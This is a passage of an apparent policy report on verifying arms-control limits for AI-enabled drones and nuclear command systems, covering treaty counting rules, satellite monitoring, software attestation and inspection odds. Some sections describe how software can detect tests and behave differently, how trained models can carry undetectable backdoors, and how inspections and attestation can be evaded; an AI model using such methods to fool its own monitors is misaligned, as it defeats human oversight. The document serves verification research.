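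START I also assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, which made the count less accurate because a missile that carried fewer still counted at the full number. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that each side needed telemetry from the other's flight tests to check the assigned number. New START counted the reentry vehicles on each missile, which was fairer but required on-site inspections. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, argues that giving up START I's limits on capability led directly to New START's main verification problems. Events since 2020 support part of that criticism, because a type rule can still work without inspectors and New START's warhead count could not.

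### Observable differences

Bombers posed a different problem, because countries use the same airframe for several jobs. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft as tankers, and they looked much like its Myasishchev heavy bombers. A strict type rule would have counted all 31 as bombers.

SALT II therefore allowed an exception for aircraft with "functionally related observable differences", meaning features that show whether an aircraft can perform a bomber's mission. Satellites had to be able to detect these features. Sealing or removing the bomb bay would qualify, but painting a stripe on the aircraft would not, because it could still drop bombs. The Soviet Union agreed to give the 31 tankers such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

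The rule was looser for existing heavy bombers that did not carry long-range cruise missiles. They needed only an external feature that set them apart from those that did, whether or not the feature affected what they could carry. By displaying such a feature, a country declared that the bomber did not carry these missiles, and the other side could see the feature by satellite. A country could still cheat, but it would have to display the feature falsely where satellites could see it.

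New START kept both ideas in a weaker form. Two versions of a bomber had to be distinguishable in satellite images or, if those were inconclusive, during an inspection. Morić and Korda cite the B-52, whose nuclear version has a small fin on each side of the fuselage. The fins are about 30 centimeters long, roughly the size of one pixel in the best commercial images.

### Two hundred aircraft and twelve tests

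SALT II contains a type rule for drones. If a country tested or deployed an uncrewed, guided aircraft to deliver a weapon, all aircraft of that type counted as weapon carriers. Unarmed drones stayed outside the definition of a cruise missile only if they looked different from armed ones on the outside. This rule would still be practical because outsiders can often see whether a drone carries weapons, though autonomy is much harder to see.

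Suppose a country has 200 uncrewed strike aircraft of one type, all flown by remote control, and a treaty caps autonomous strike aircraft at 250. If the country tests 12 of its aircraft in an autonomous mode, all 200 count toward the cap under the type rule, which leaves room for only 50 more.

| Counting rule | Aircraft counted | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only aircraft with the autonomous mode installed | 12 | Outsiders cannot tell which 12 |
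| Every aircraft of a tested type | 200 | Somebody has to detect the tests |
| The same, but the 12 form a separate variant | 12 | A software update can convert the other 188 |
| Every armed uncrewed aircraft | 200 | Also counts aircraft that people always control |

The type rule would discourage casual experiments, since an air force that wanted a dozen autonomous aircraft would have to use up 200 places under the limit. But once it had done so, it would have no reason to keep the other 188 aircraft under remote control, so a rule intended to limit autonomy could spread it.

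**Hidden testing.** The country would save 200 places by keeping its tests secret, which would be far easier than it was with missiles. An observer who sees a drone bomb a target on a test range cannot tell whether a person approved the attack. The lack of a radio link might be a clue, but the country could transmit meaningless signals throughout the flight. It could also do most of its testing in simulation or on another aircraft. The US Air Force has already flown AI combat software in the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. An uncrewed aircraft that later received such software might need only a few test flights of its own.

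The type rule raises the penalty for getting caught, because proof of one secret test would add 200 aircraft to the count at once. But the accused government would probably deny that the test was autonomous, and judging by the arguments over the Kargu-2 and the V2U, outsiders would probably find it hard to prove otherwise.

**Separate variants.** The country might instead declare its 12 aircraft a new variant and argue that the other 188 should not count. Under SALT II's logic, the 188 would then need an observable difference showing that they cannot attack by themselves. Such a difference is hard to think of, because an autonomous aircraft can carry the same cameras, command-operated weapons and data link that a remote pilot needs, and leave the data link switched off. The remaining difference is in the computer, and even the processor may be identical.

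A software update defeats this arrangement. Turning a tanker back into a bomber takes weeks of hangar work and requires new parts. Morić and Korda cite a Sandia National Laboratories estimate that loading one large Russian SS-18 missile into its silo took about 12 hours and used heavy vehicles that satellites can detect. In that time, ground crews could update 188 aircraft by plugging in a cable, without changing how any of them looked.

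The last rule in the table is the only one that outsiders could check reliably. It counts any armed uncrewed aircraft above a certain size, whether a person or software chooses its targets. But it would also limit remotely piloted aircraft that all three powers already use and regard as legitimate, so the cap would have to be high. A high cap would do little to restrain autonomy, but each power would know how many aircraft the others could convert to autonomous targeting overnight.

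### The "new kinds" clause

Article V of New START was meant to address weapons that nobody had built yet, and it treated "new types" differently from "new kinds". A new type was a missile or bomber that met the treaty's existing definitions, and it counted automatically. A new kind was an offensive weapon of strategic range that met none of those definitions.

If one country believed that the other was developing a new kind, it could raise the question in the commission. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, this provision only emphasized a right that both already had. The treaty did not oblige the other country to delay deployment while they talked. The United States had also said during the negotiations that it would not treat future non-nuclear weapons of strategic range as new kinds if they fell outside the existing definitions. It thereby reserved the right to keep a long-range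 conventional drone out of the treaty.

Russia tested the clause in 2018, when Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* notes that the existing rules covered two of them, the Sarmat intercontinental missile and Avangard, a maneuvering glider that rides on an intercontinental missile. The rules did not cover others, including Poseidon and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. American officials wanted to discuss these as new kinds of strategic arms, but Russian officials replied that the two countries would have to amend the treaty first. New START expired without counting either weapon, although Putin had announced a long-distance test of Burevestnik in October 2025.

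The federation argued that the uncounted weapons were too few to upset the strategic balance, which was probably right. The precedent is still a bad one for AI, because new weapons may appear faster than diplomats can meet. A successor could reverse the default, so that a weapon challenged by one party would count provisionally after, say, six months unless both agreed to exclude it. Its owner would have to exhibit it in the meantime. To limit frivolous challenges, each party might get only one or two a year.

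Even a stronger clause would apply only to new weapons. An old drone that can choose its own targets after an update is neither a new type nor a new kind under New START's definitions, which for missiles depend on features such as length, diameter, fuel and number of stages.

### Satellites in place of inspectors

Russia has refused inspections since 2022, so several proposals for a follow-on agreement try to do without them. Morić and Korda's is the most detailed. They would keep New START's limits, data exchanges and notifications, but replace visits with what they call "cooperative technical means". Under national technical means, a country only promises not to obstruct the other's satellites. Under the cooperative version, it would actively show its weapons to them:

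- **Silos and submarines:** on request, the host would open a silo door or missile hatch during a satellite pass.
- **Warheads:** the host would take the cover off a missile's front section so that a satellite could photograph the reentry vehicles.
- **Bombers and mobile launchers:** each would carry a large code that a satellite could read.
- **Storage sites:** the host would lay metal chains across access roads, so that a passing truck would disturb them and leave a trace in radar images.

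AI would do the routine monitoring. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, would image air bases continually, and software would detect, classify and count the bombers. It would then direct sharper optical cameras to read the codes once the sky cleared. Other software would compare radar images of storage sites and alert analysts to unusual activity. This is a much safer use of AI than early warning because people would have time to check the alerts.

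Satellites are very good at finding large construction projects. In 2021, researchers outside government discovered 320 new Chinese missile silos (Korda 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*). The State Department's report also partly supports the proposal. Even without inspections or Russian data, American officials had "high confidence" that Russia conducted no large-scale activity above the limits in 2024.

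The same report says that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of that year. Morić and Korda accept that satellites would miss some small-scale cheating, though their plan would reduce the problem. A satellite can count the cones on an open missile, but it cannot distinguish a nuclear warhead from a decoy, which an inspector with a radiation detector could do. The count would therefore give only the maximum number of warheads on the missile. Commercial images may not even show whether an open submarine tube holds a missile. Government satellites can take sharper images. One that Trump posted in 2019 had a resolution of about 10 centimeters, around three times sharper than most of the best commercial images.

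The plan depends on sustained cooperation from both militaries. A host could paint the same code on two bombers at different bases, and only images taken at nearly the same time would reveal the duplication. The plan also asks countries to leave bombers in the open, which Russia has had good reason to avoid since Ukraine's drone attack of June 2025. Morić and Korda say that the plan would not be politically difficult, but that seems optimistic for Russia, whose government now wants roofs over its aircraft.

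As a temporary replacement for New START, the plan is still much better than nothing, and it might be the most Moscow would accept. In the example above, it would confirm that the country has 200 aircraft and show where they are parked, but it would not help anyone find the 12.

### Which tools would work for AI-enabled hardware

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed three families of nuclear agreement: nonproliferation treaties, limits on American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and test bans. The strongest verification system in each family had no known major failures, but weaker ones did fail. In Iraq, for example, international inspectors focused on the nuclear facilities the government had declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb using undeclared ones.

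This record is encouraging, but it includes only violations that were eventually discovered, and few countries attempted serious ones. Baker also applies the lessons to the specialized chips that companies use to train AI. Those chips are housed together in huge buildings, while a drone's processor may be the size of a coin and may also be sold for use in cameras or cars.

New START's tools would work better for some weapons than for others:

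| Tool | Large uncrewed aircraft and ships | Small drones |
|---|---|---|
| Declared totals and locations | Yes | Rough production figures at best |
| Notice of movements and new production | Yes | No, there are too many |
| Serial numbers | Yes | Possible at the factory, useless after that |
| Inspections | Yes, to count them and check for nuclear equipment | Only at a few declared sites |
| Satellite counts | Yes, unless they are under cover | No |
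| Type rule based on carrying weapons | Yes | Yes, but nobody could check the total |
| Type rule based on autonomous tests | Weak | Very weak |
| Observable differences | For payload and range, not for autonomy | No |

The best candidates for counting are aircraft such as the American MQ-9, the Russian S-70 and the Chinese GJ-11. Each is at least as large as many fighter jets or has a comparable wingspan, and countries keep them at air bases. By contrast, no inspection system could have counted Ukraine's smuggled quadcopters in advance.

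Nuclear payload is the most promising feature to restrict. A treaty could ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft and let inspectors look for the special mounts and wiring that such weapons need, as they did when they examined converted bombers. Russia's complaint about the B-52H suggests that negotiators should agree on exactly what counts as proof before anyone modifies an aircraft, and should choose modifications that take a long time to reverse.

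Baker also found that every strong verification system grew out of a weaker one. Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of intercontinental ones. The equivalent for a New START successor would be a yearly exchange of data on armed uncrewed aircraft above a few tons, with serial numbers and one exhibition of each type. Even this would need experienced staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns that funding cuts at the State Department, the US nuclear weapons agency's nonproliferation office and the office that coordinates American intelligence have reduced the capacity to carry out any follow-on agreement.

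## Whether an inspector can verify what software does

Inspectors enforcing a limit on AI would need evidence about a computer program, whereas New START's inspectors counted physical objects. Russia has reportedly argued that nobody can verify limits on AI in nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3).

The evidence that Russia relies on this argument is thin. Rodgers and Horschig report it in one sentence and do not quote a Russian official. Russia gave other reasons in October 2025 when it explained its vote against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate called the text premature because states had not agreed what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. The delegate also opposed a UN expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament, arguing that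 such work should wait until states know what a particular treaty requires. Waiting makes some sense for warheads, which inspectors have decades of experience counting, but less for software, because negotiators cannot tell which limits are practical until somebody has tested ways to check them.

The US commission that recommended human authority over nuclear use in 2021 also called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", as Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible*. This objection combines three claims: code is secret, code can change after an inspection, and nobody can infer a program's behavior from its code.

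### Secret, changeable and hard to read

No government would let a rival read its warning software, but inspectors have verified facts about secret objects before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked alike from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. They add that AI has no comparable physical measurement. Even so, secrecy does not rule out a test that answers one narrow question without letting inspectors read the code.

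The claim that software can be changed after an inspection is the hardest to answer. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, wrote that making a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch. Even if inspectors read the whole program and found nothing wrong, the owner could upload a different version after they left. Technical methods can make such a change easier to detect, but they cannot prevent it.

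Armed forces have reasons not to rely on software they have never used. Gubrud and Altmann expected powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing that would be hard to hide. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly argues that how fast militaries absorb AI matters more than how fast AI improves. These points apply best to new capabilities, because a country could test an autonomous mode before the treaty took effect, store it and reinstall it years later, when its crews would need only a short refresher.

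Rice's theorem, proved in the early 1950s, implies that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever do a particular thing. But engineers can write a particular program so that such a proof is possible. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The proof took years for roughly 9,000 lines of code.

Neural networks are much harder to verify. A trained model consists of millions or billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to an instruction such as "attack without approval". Fujimoto and Benz judge that methods for interpreting these numbers are not mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. The owner might also hide something in the model on purpose. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever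 trains a model can plant a trigger that no practical test of its inputs and outputs would find.

An inspector can, however, check some treaty rules without knowing how a model reaches its conclusions. To check a ban on AI-only launch, an inspector needs to know whether any software output can reach the launch equipment without a person's action. The inspector can find this out by examining the wiring and a small amount of ordinary code. If an officer has to turn a key that physically closes a circuit, the neural network's reasoning does not matter. This method does not work for drones, because the computer that recognizes targets also steers and fires, and the operator's approval is just one more signal inside it.

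### What each method proves and reveals

Researchers have proposed several ways to check software without simply trusting its owner.

| Method | What it can prove | What it reveals | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised code review | The code shown follows the rule | Nearly everything | The installed program may differ |
| Registered fingerprint | The program has not changed since registration | When updates occur | The registered program may break the rule |
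| Attestation | A particular computer started the registered program | When that computer is running | The owner can tamper with the chip or use another computer |
| Sealed record | A person commanded a past attack | Little, until someone opens it | The evidence arrives after the attack |
| Behavioral test | How the software acted in the cases tried | How well the system performs | The software may recognize the test |
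| Information barrier | The answer to one agreed question | Ideally only that answer | Both sides must trust the device |

In a supervised code review, inspectors would read the program in a guarded room and take nothing away. Britain's experience with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei shows that such a review may verify little. From 2010, security-cleared staff at a center in Banbury examined Huawei's code for British networks. In 2018 the center's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the staff could not confirm that the code they had read matched the code running in the networks. A nuclear command would have much less reason to cooperate than Huawei, which had a strong commercial incentive.

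A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, addresses that problem. A hash function turns a file into a short number. Changing a single bit of the file changes the number, and nobody can reconstruct the program from the number. The owner would register the number when the treaty took effect, and inspectors would later compute it again from the installed copy. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, discusses several such mechanisms. According to its summary, hashed software would also give inspectors a long-term record of how the system is supposed to be designed.

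Updates make fingerprints awkward to use. If engineers patch a warning system every month, inspectors receive 12 new fingerprints a year and learn from each only that the owner has registered something different. Reviewing every patch before installation would leave known security holes open during the review. A better arrangement would put the human-approval function in a small, separate module that rarely changed, and register only that module. Engineers could then update the analysis software freely. A module no larger than the seL4 microkernel might be small enough to prove correct.

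Other cryptographic tools could reduce what the owner has to disclose. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that uses commitments, which are sealed digital records that their owner cannot secretly alter. It also uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without disclosing the data. A similar system might show that every command post had registered the same approval module without revealing where the posts were. But the proof would concern only the records, and it would still be valid if an official had entered false data.

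Attestation goes further by linking the fingerprint to a working computer:

1. A manufacturer puts a secret key inside a security chip, and the inspectors receive a matching public key.
2. When the computer starts, the chip records the fingerprint of each program before it runs.
3. The inspectors send a random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the fingerprints.
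5. The inspectors check the signature and compare the fingerprints with the registered ones.

The random number stops the owner from replaying an old answer. The chip is the weak point, because a treaty party would keep its own computers for years and could attack them with laboratory equipment. In October 2025 American researchers published the TEE.fail attack, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from Intel server processors. The parties would also have to agree on a manufacturer, but Russia would not put an American security chip in its nuclear command system, and the United States would not accept a Russian one.

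Much recent work on attestation concerns a different problem. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) considers a US–Chinese agreement to declare large AI training runs, with tamper-evident records from the chips that perform them. A data center that trains a leading model is hard to hide because it uses so much power, but a finished model may run on a single computer in a bunker. Inspectors who received a valid attestation from one machine could not rule out that the actual computation ran on a second.

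Gubrud and Altmann instead propose checking human control after an attack. For every strike by a remotely operated weapon, the owner would keep a record of what the operator saw and commanded, with video of the operator's hands on the controls. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to inspection, would store a hash of this record and the time. It would send the hash to a second box on the weapon, which would log when the weapon fired. An international organization would periodically collect the hashes. Months later, the organization could request the original record of a random or suspicious strike and check that it matched the hash.

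The command must have an earlier time stamp than the shot, and the hash on the weapon shows that the weapon and its control station were in contact. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person, or for a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could control. Armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks, so the extra cost would be small. Weapons that destroy themselves on impact also destroy the box they carry, so they would have to send their data to the control station just before the attack, which would be difficult under jamming.

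A sealed record is also weaker evidence of human judgment than its designers hoped. A program could issue the command while an operator at the console approved everything. AI can now generate convincing video, so a cheating state might also fabricate footage of an operator before the box stored its hash. The glass box would still stop that state from changing its account after an investigation began.

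Evidence that arrives months after a nuclear attack is useless, so sealed records would be more helpful for false alarms. Each time warning software reported a possible attack, the system could seal the officer's own assessment before displaying the model's estimate. If a dangerous false alarm later became public, the country could open that record, without opening any others, to show that a person had made the assessment.

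Inspectors could test a command system without reading its code by feeding it simulated attacks, asking the officers to do nothing, and checking whether the system produced a launch order. Ruling out rare errors requires many more tests. If software passes n independent tests without a failure, there is 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases, inspectors would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble a real attack, and nobody has data from one.

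Software can also behave differently when someone is testing it. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and reduce pollution only during the test. About 11 million cars had the software. A weapon's software could similarly keep an autonomous mode disabled until it detected a particular date, location or coded signal.

An information barrier is a device that takes a secret measurement and displays only an agreed answer, such as a green or red light. Britain and Norway built one for warhead inspections, in a project that Altmann cites as a model for future work on software. For a drone, a sealed computer could load the control program, check its fingerprint, run a set of tests, show one light and erase its memory. The owner would fear that the device had secretly kept a copy of the program, and the inspectors that the owner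 had rigged the light. To reassure each other, the two sides could build a batch of devices together. Each side would pick some at random to take home and dismantle, and the inspectors would use the rest.

The barrier is easier to fool with software than with warheads. To pass off a fake warhead, a country would need something that emitted the right radiation, but it could easily copy a compliant program. Inspectors would therefore have to choose the drone themselves and make sure the device read the drone's own memory.

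The CSET summary describes two physical checks that would not require reading any code. Inspectors could look for AI chips and trace which parts of a weapon the chips control. This might work in a launch center, which has no obvious need for such chips, but not in a drone that may lawfully use them for navigation. Inspectors could also attach a monitor that detects changes in the faint radio emissions from a computer's circuits. But a military would suspect that the monitor was being used to spy, because the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed in 1985 that such emissions could reveal what was on a screen.

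### The odds of finding a violation

Suppose a country has 100 systems and installs prohibited software on five of them. Inspectors choose systems at random and always recognize the software when they see it. If they inspect n systems, the probability of finding at least one violation is:

P = 1 − C(95, n) / C(100, n)

C(95, n) is the number of ways to choose n systems from the 95 compliant ones, and C(100, n) is the number of ways to choose n from all 100. Dividing the first by the second gives the chance that n random inspections find no violation. With ten inspections, that chance is about 0.58, so the inspectors have about a 42% chance of finding a violation. They need 37 inspections for a 90% chance. The table shows how the chance of finding a violation changes with the number of violations.

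| Systems inspected | 1 violation | 5 violations | 20 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 90% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 99% |
| 37 | 37% | 91% | Over 99.9% |

These odds are tolerable for drones, because five autonomous drones among 100 would not decide a war. They are poor for nuclear command, where one computer with the power to launch would be enough to decide one. Inspectors would have to examine 90 out of 100 computers to have a 90% chance of finding it.

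The figures also assume that inspectors always recognize prohibited software when they inspect it. If each inspection had a 50% chance of recognizing it, 37 inspections would find at least one of the five violations about 64% of the time, not 91%.

No formula can determine how high the odds of detecting a violation should be. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. Daley observes that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

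Even a perfect inspection shows only what software was installed that day. New START inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice before they arrived in the country. If replacing the software on one system took 15 minutes, ten crews could replace it on all 100 in two and a half hours. A country could remove the prohibited version before the inspectors came and put it back that evening, and they would have no chance of detecting it however many systems they examined. Surprise visits would stop the country from removing the software in advance, but not from reinstalling it after the inspectors left.

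Breakout by software update would therefore be much faster than loading extra warheads onto missiles, and satellites could not detect it. Attestation could help by replacing occasional inspections with a daily report from each computer. A country that wanted to break out would have to forge the reports or stop sending them, and stopping would itself alert the other side. That alert would be useful months before a war, but the other side could do little with it an hour before an attack. Daley similarly argues that a system that detects a forbidden AI training run only after someone has copied the finished model provides information rather than warning.

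Insiders can also provide evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts that the Soviet Union secretly violated the treaty banning biological weapons, which has no formal inspections, until defectors revealed the program. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to oblige soldiers and citizens to report violations. A programmer who wrote a hidden autonomous mode would know far more about it than an inspector could learn in a day. But the Soviet program ran for almost two decades before a senior defector exposed its scale, and an authoritarian government can make reporting extremely dangerous.

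### What monitoring gives away

More intrusive inspections would improve the odds, but they might also make an agreement impossible. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model of two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other monitors it. Let t be the chance that monitoring detects cheating. If t is too low, the first state gains by cheating. If it is too high, the monitoring reveals so much about the first state's defenses that the other side gains more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if:

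lowest t that deters cheating ≤ highest t that is safe to allow

The minimum chance of detecting a violation that a rival will accept rises when a state can arm quickly or when cheating would bring a large advantage. The maximum that the host can safely allow falls when other secrets are in the same place as the object under inspection. Suppose a rival needs a 60% chance of detecting a violation, but any monitoring that achieves more than 40% also exposes the host to attack. No number of inspections would then satisfy both governments. A device that revealed less of the host's other secrets might raise the safe maximum to 70% and make a deal possible.

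Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office responsible for his security, although it had stopped its banned weapons programs by 1996. It feared that inspectors would help the United States overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Many American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which was one of the causes of the 2003 invasion. The case shows that a refusal to allow inspections is poor evidence of cheating.

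The INF negotiations ended better. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized it could not let Soviet inspectors into its factories for stealth aircraft and radars. The two sides settled for narrower access, including a sensor at a Soviet missile plant that could identify a banned missile without revealing details of the permitted ones. The deal depended on better equipment, but also on the Soviet leadership's conclusion that its generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

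Warning software would be very difficult to verify because inspecting the code could reveal how to defeat it. Suppose the code ignores infrared signals below a certain brightness to avoid false alarms. An enemy who knew that limit could try to build a rocket with a dimmer exhaust, or produce false signals just bright enough to trigger an alarm. Inspectors looking for a machine-learning model might also learn how the system combines its sensors, how it operates when one fails, and which computer an attacker should disable first, because this information would be in or near the code they came to check.

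A ban on AI-only launch may also need only modest monitoring, because governments would have little reason to cheat. A secret automatic launch system would neither disarm an enemy nor deter one. Western studies cited by SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) also find broad agreement among Russian experts that people should remain central to decisions on nuclear use. Governments have more reason to cheat on limits on autonomous weapons, which offer direct advantages in battle, such as faster reactions and resistance to jamming.

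Coe and Vaynman's model covers deliberate cheating for military gain, but not a frightened leader who orders an automatic system in a crisis, or a contractor who bypasses an approval step because it slows the software down. Either could cause a disaster without giving the country any advantage. National audits would protect against the contractor better than foreign inspections would, because the government's own auditors could read the code.

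Coe and Vaynman suggest three ways to ease the conflict between transparency and security: a trusted third party, better remote sensors, and more open societies. None would help much with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The United States, Russia and China probably would not all let the same outside organization near their launch systems. Satellites cannot see how software is configured, and even open societies keep their nuclear codes secret.

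Software is also hard to control for two reasons identified in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023): outsiders cannot easily distinguish military from civilian use, and the technology is deeply built into the wider economy. A missile silo is easy to distinguish and has no civilian purpose, whereas a program that recognizes trucks might serve a delivery company or a drone. Uppsala University (2026) notes that a military can adapt a logistics model to select targets.

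AI could worsen the conflict between verification and secrecy. Daley points out that better analysis helps a monitor detect violations but also helps it infer secrets from harmless-looking data. Daily attestations from a warning center, for instance, might reveal when its computers fail or how often engineers update them. A rival could store the data and study it later with better tools. The host would then share less, and the other side would have more doubts about compliance.

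Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring so that the host can check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. The approval module described earlier would suit this approach because it contains no thresholds or sensor data. Inspectors could verify that module without examining the warning software. Daley thinks it is unproven whether such filtering can withstand a hostile state, so the parties should test it on systems that have no connection to nuclear weapons.

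### The 1994 detargeting pledge

The United States and Russia have already made a nuclear agreement about a software setting that neither could verify. On 14 January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by 30 May their countries would stop targeting strategic missiles at each other. According to the Public Papers of the Presidents (1994), the two countries would no longer operate nuclear forces, day to day, "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries". Britain made a similar arrangement with Russia, and the United States and China announced one in 1998.

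To carry out the pledge, the United States kept no targeting information in three of its four types of strategic missile, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant reference for its guidance system, so crews aimed it at an area of open ocean. Russia gave its missiles "zero flight missions", as the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, translated the term.

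Either country could reverse these changes in minutes, perhaps seconds. Feiveson (2000), in *How to lengthen the nuclear fuse*, called the pact symbolic because the missiles kept their wartime targets in computer memory. That seems to contradict the federation's account of the American missiles, though they could both be right if Feiveson was including the memory of computers in the launch centers. Either way, the pact gave leaders no meaningful extra time in a crisis.

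The practical benefit of the detargeting pledge was that a missile launched by mistake, with no target or one in the ocean, would be much less likely to destroy a city. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* argued in 1994 that the pledge made accidental nuclear war less likely even though outsiders could not confirm the new settings. But Blair said that Russian missiles would automatically return to their previous targets after an accidental launch, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997). If he was right, the pledge protected Russians somewhat from an accidental American launch but did little to protect Americans from a Russian one.

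The title of that article refers to a mistake Yeltsin made in Paris in May 1997, when he announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly explained that he meant only that Russia would change their targeting. Inspectors could have confirmed the removal of warheads, which would have been a major act of disarmament, but they could not see a change in targeting because it left every missile looking the same.

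The pledge did have political value. It was one sign that relations had improved since the Cold War, and it required neither years of negotiation nor access to secret sites. But it depended on good relations and could not protect them. In February 2008 Putin used targeting as a threat, saying Russia might have to aim missiles at Ukraine if it joined NATO and hosted American missile defenses.

A pledge against AI-only launch would resemble detargeting if it only required governments to switch off an automatic mode. Russia's 2026 statement on human involvement is already a promise of this kind. Other governments cannot check it, but they can cite it as a public commitment if Russian policy changes.

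A treaty could require each country to build its launch system so that software has no electrical path to the launch equipment until a person connects the two by hand. Foreign inspectors might never see the circuit, and a determined government could rewire it. But rewiring would take technicians and time at every site, and neither a programming error nor a remote hacker could do it.

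## Rules for warning systems: limits, non-interference and shared data

Warning systems need rules of their own, because a break in the launch circuit would not help a country whose warning software misread a rocket or whose radar an enemy had hacked. Washington and Moscow set precedents for such rules when they began regulating warning systems in the early 1970s.

### The ABM Treaty's radar rules

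The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defenses against long-range missiles. Each country could defend two areas, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors in each. Negotiators also restricted radars, because a nationwide defense would need very large ones that take years to build. A country that already had those radars could quickly exceed the treaty's limits by adding interceptors.

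Early warning complicated this because a radar that can detect a warhead thousands of kilometers away may also be able to help aim an interceptor at it. In July 1970 the US delegation said that the Soviet warning radars known in the West as Hen House had "a significant ABM potential", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). The delegation added that the United States would object if the Soviet Union placed more air defense missiles around the radars.

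Article VI of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (FAS) allows new warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A coastal radar facing the sea detects incoming missiles early, but it is much less useful for defending inland cities because the warheads fly over it and out of its view.

A second rule applied to other large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. Their "potential", defined as average transmitted power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square meters, could not exceed three million. A radar with an average transmitted power of 100 kilowatts and a 30-square-meter antenna would be at the limit.

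The threshold did not apply to warning radars on a country's periphery, radars at permitted defense sites and test ranges, or radars used to track objects in space or serve as national technical means of verification. Satellite images could show whether a radar stood on the border, but not what it was for.

The treaty also had a type rule, under which a radar counted as part of a missile defense if its type had been "tested in an ABM mode", for example by tracking a target missile during an interceptor test. In 1978 the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body, agreed that this term would not apply to warning or space-tracking radars. Warning radars routinely track missiles, so the rule could have classified all of them as part of a missile defense. A type rule for warning software would have a similar problem, because engineers could quietly test an attack-assessment model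 on every launch the sensors recorded.

### Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American spy satellite detected a ten-story radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Analysts concluded that work had been going on for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The site was more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border, and the antenna faced northeast across 4,600 kilometers of Soviet territory. Both its location and its direction therefore broke the rule on warning radars.

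Moscow replied that the radar would track objects in space, and that the treaty allowed radars for that purpose anywhere. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, President Ronald Reagan's secret instructions for a 1988 review of the treaty, gives the American rebuttal. The antenna's angle suited it to watching the horizon, where missiles first appear. The radar would rarely see satellites in higher orbits, which other Soviet radars could track better. It also filled a large gap in Soviet missile warning.

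Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet Communist Party official who worked on arms control, conceded in an internal note of December 1986 that the radar contradicted Article VI. He wrote that the antenna faced inward to cover the northeastern direction of missile attack. The note, which George Washington University has published, supports the American finding of a violation but weakens Washington's suspicion that Moscow was preparing a nationwide missile defense. The Soviet military probably wanted a warning radar and chose a cheaper site than the remote northeastern coast.

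Getting rid of the radar took six years. Moscow let a US congressional group tour the site in 1987 and stopped construction that October. In 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if Washington promised to stay in the treaty for nine or ten more years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze also suggested turning the radar into an international space center, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The Americans insisted that Moscow demolish it, including the foundations.

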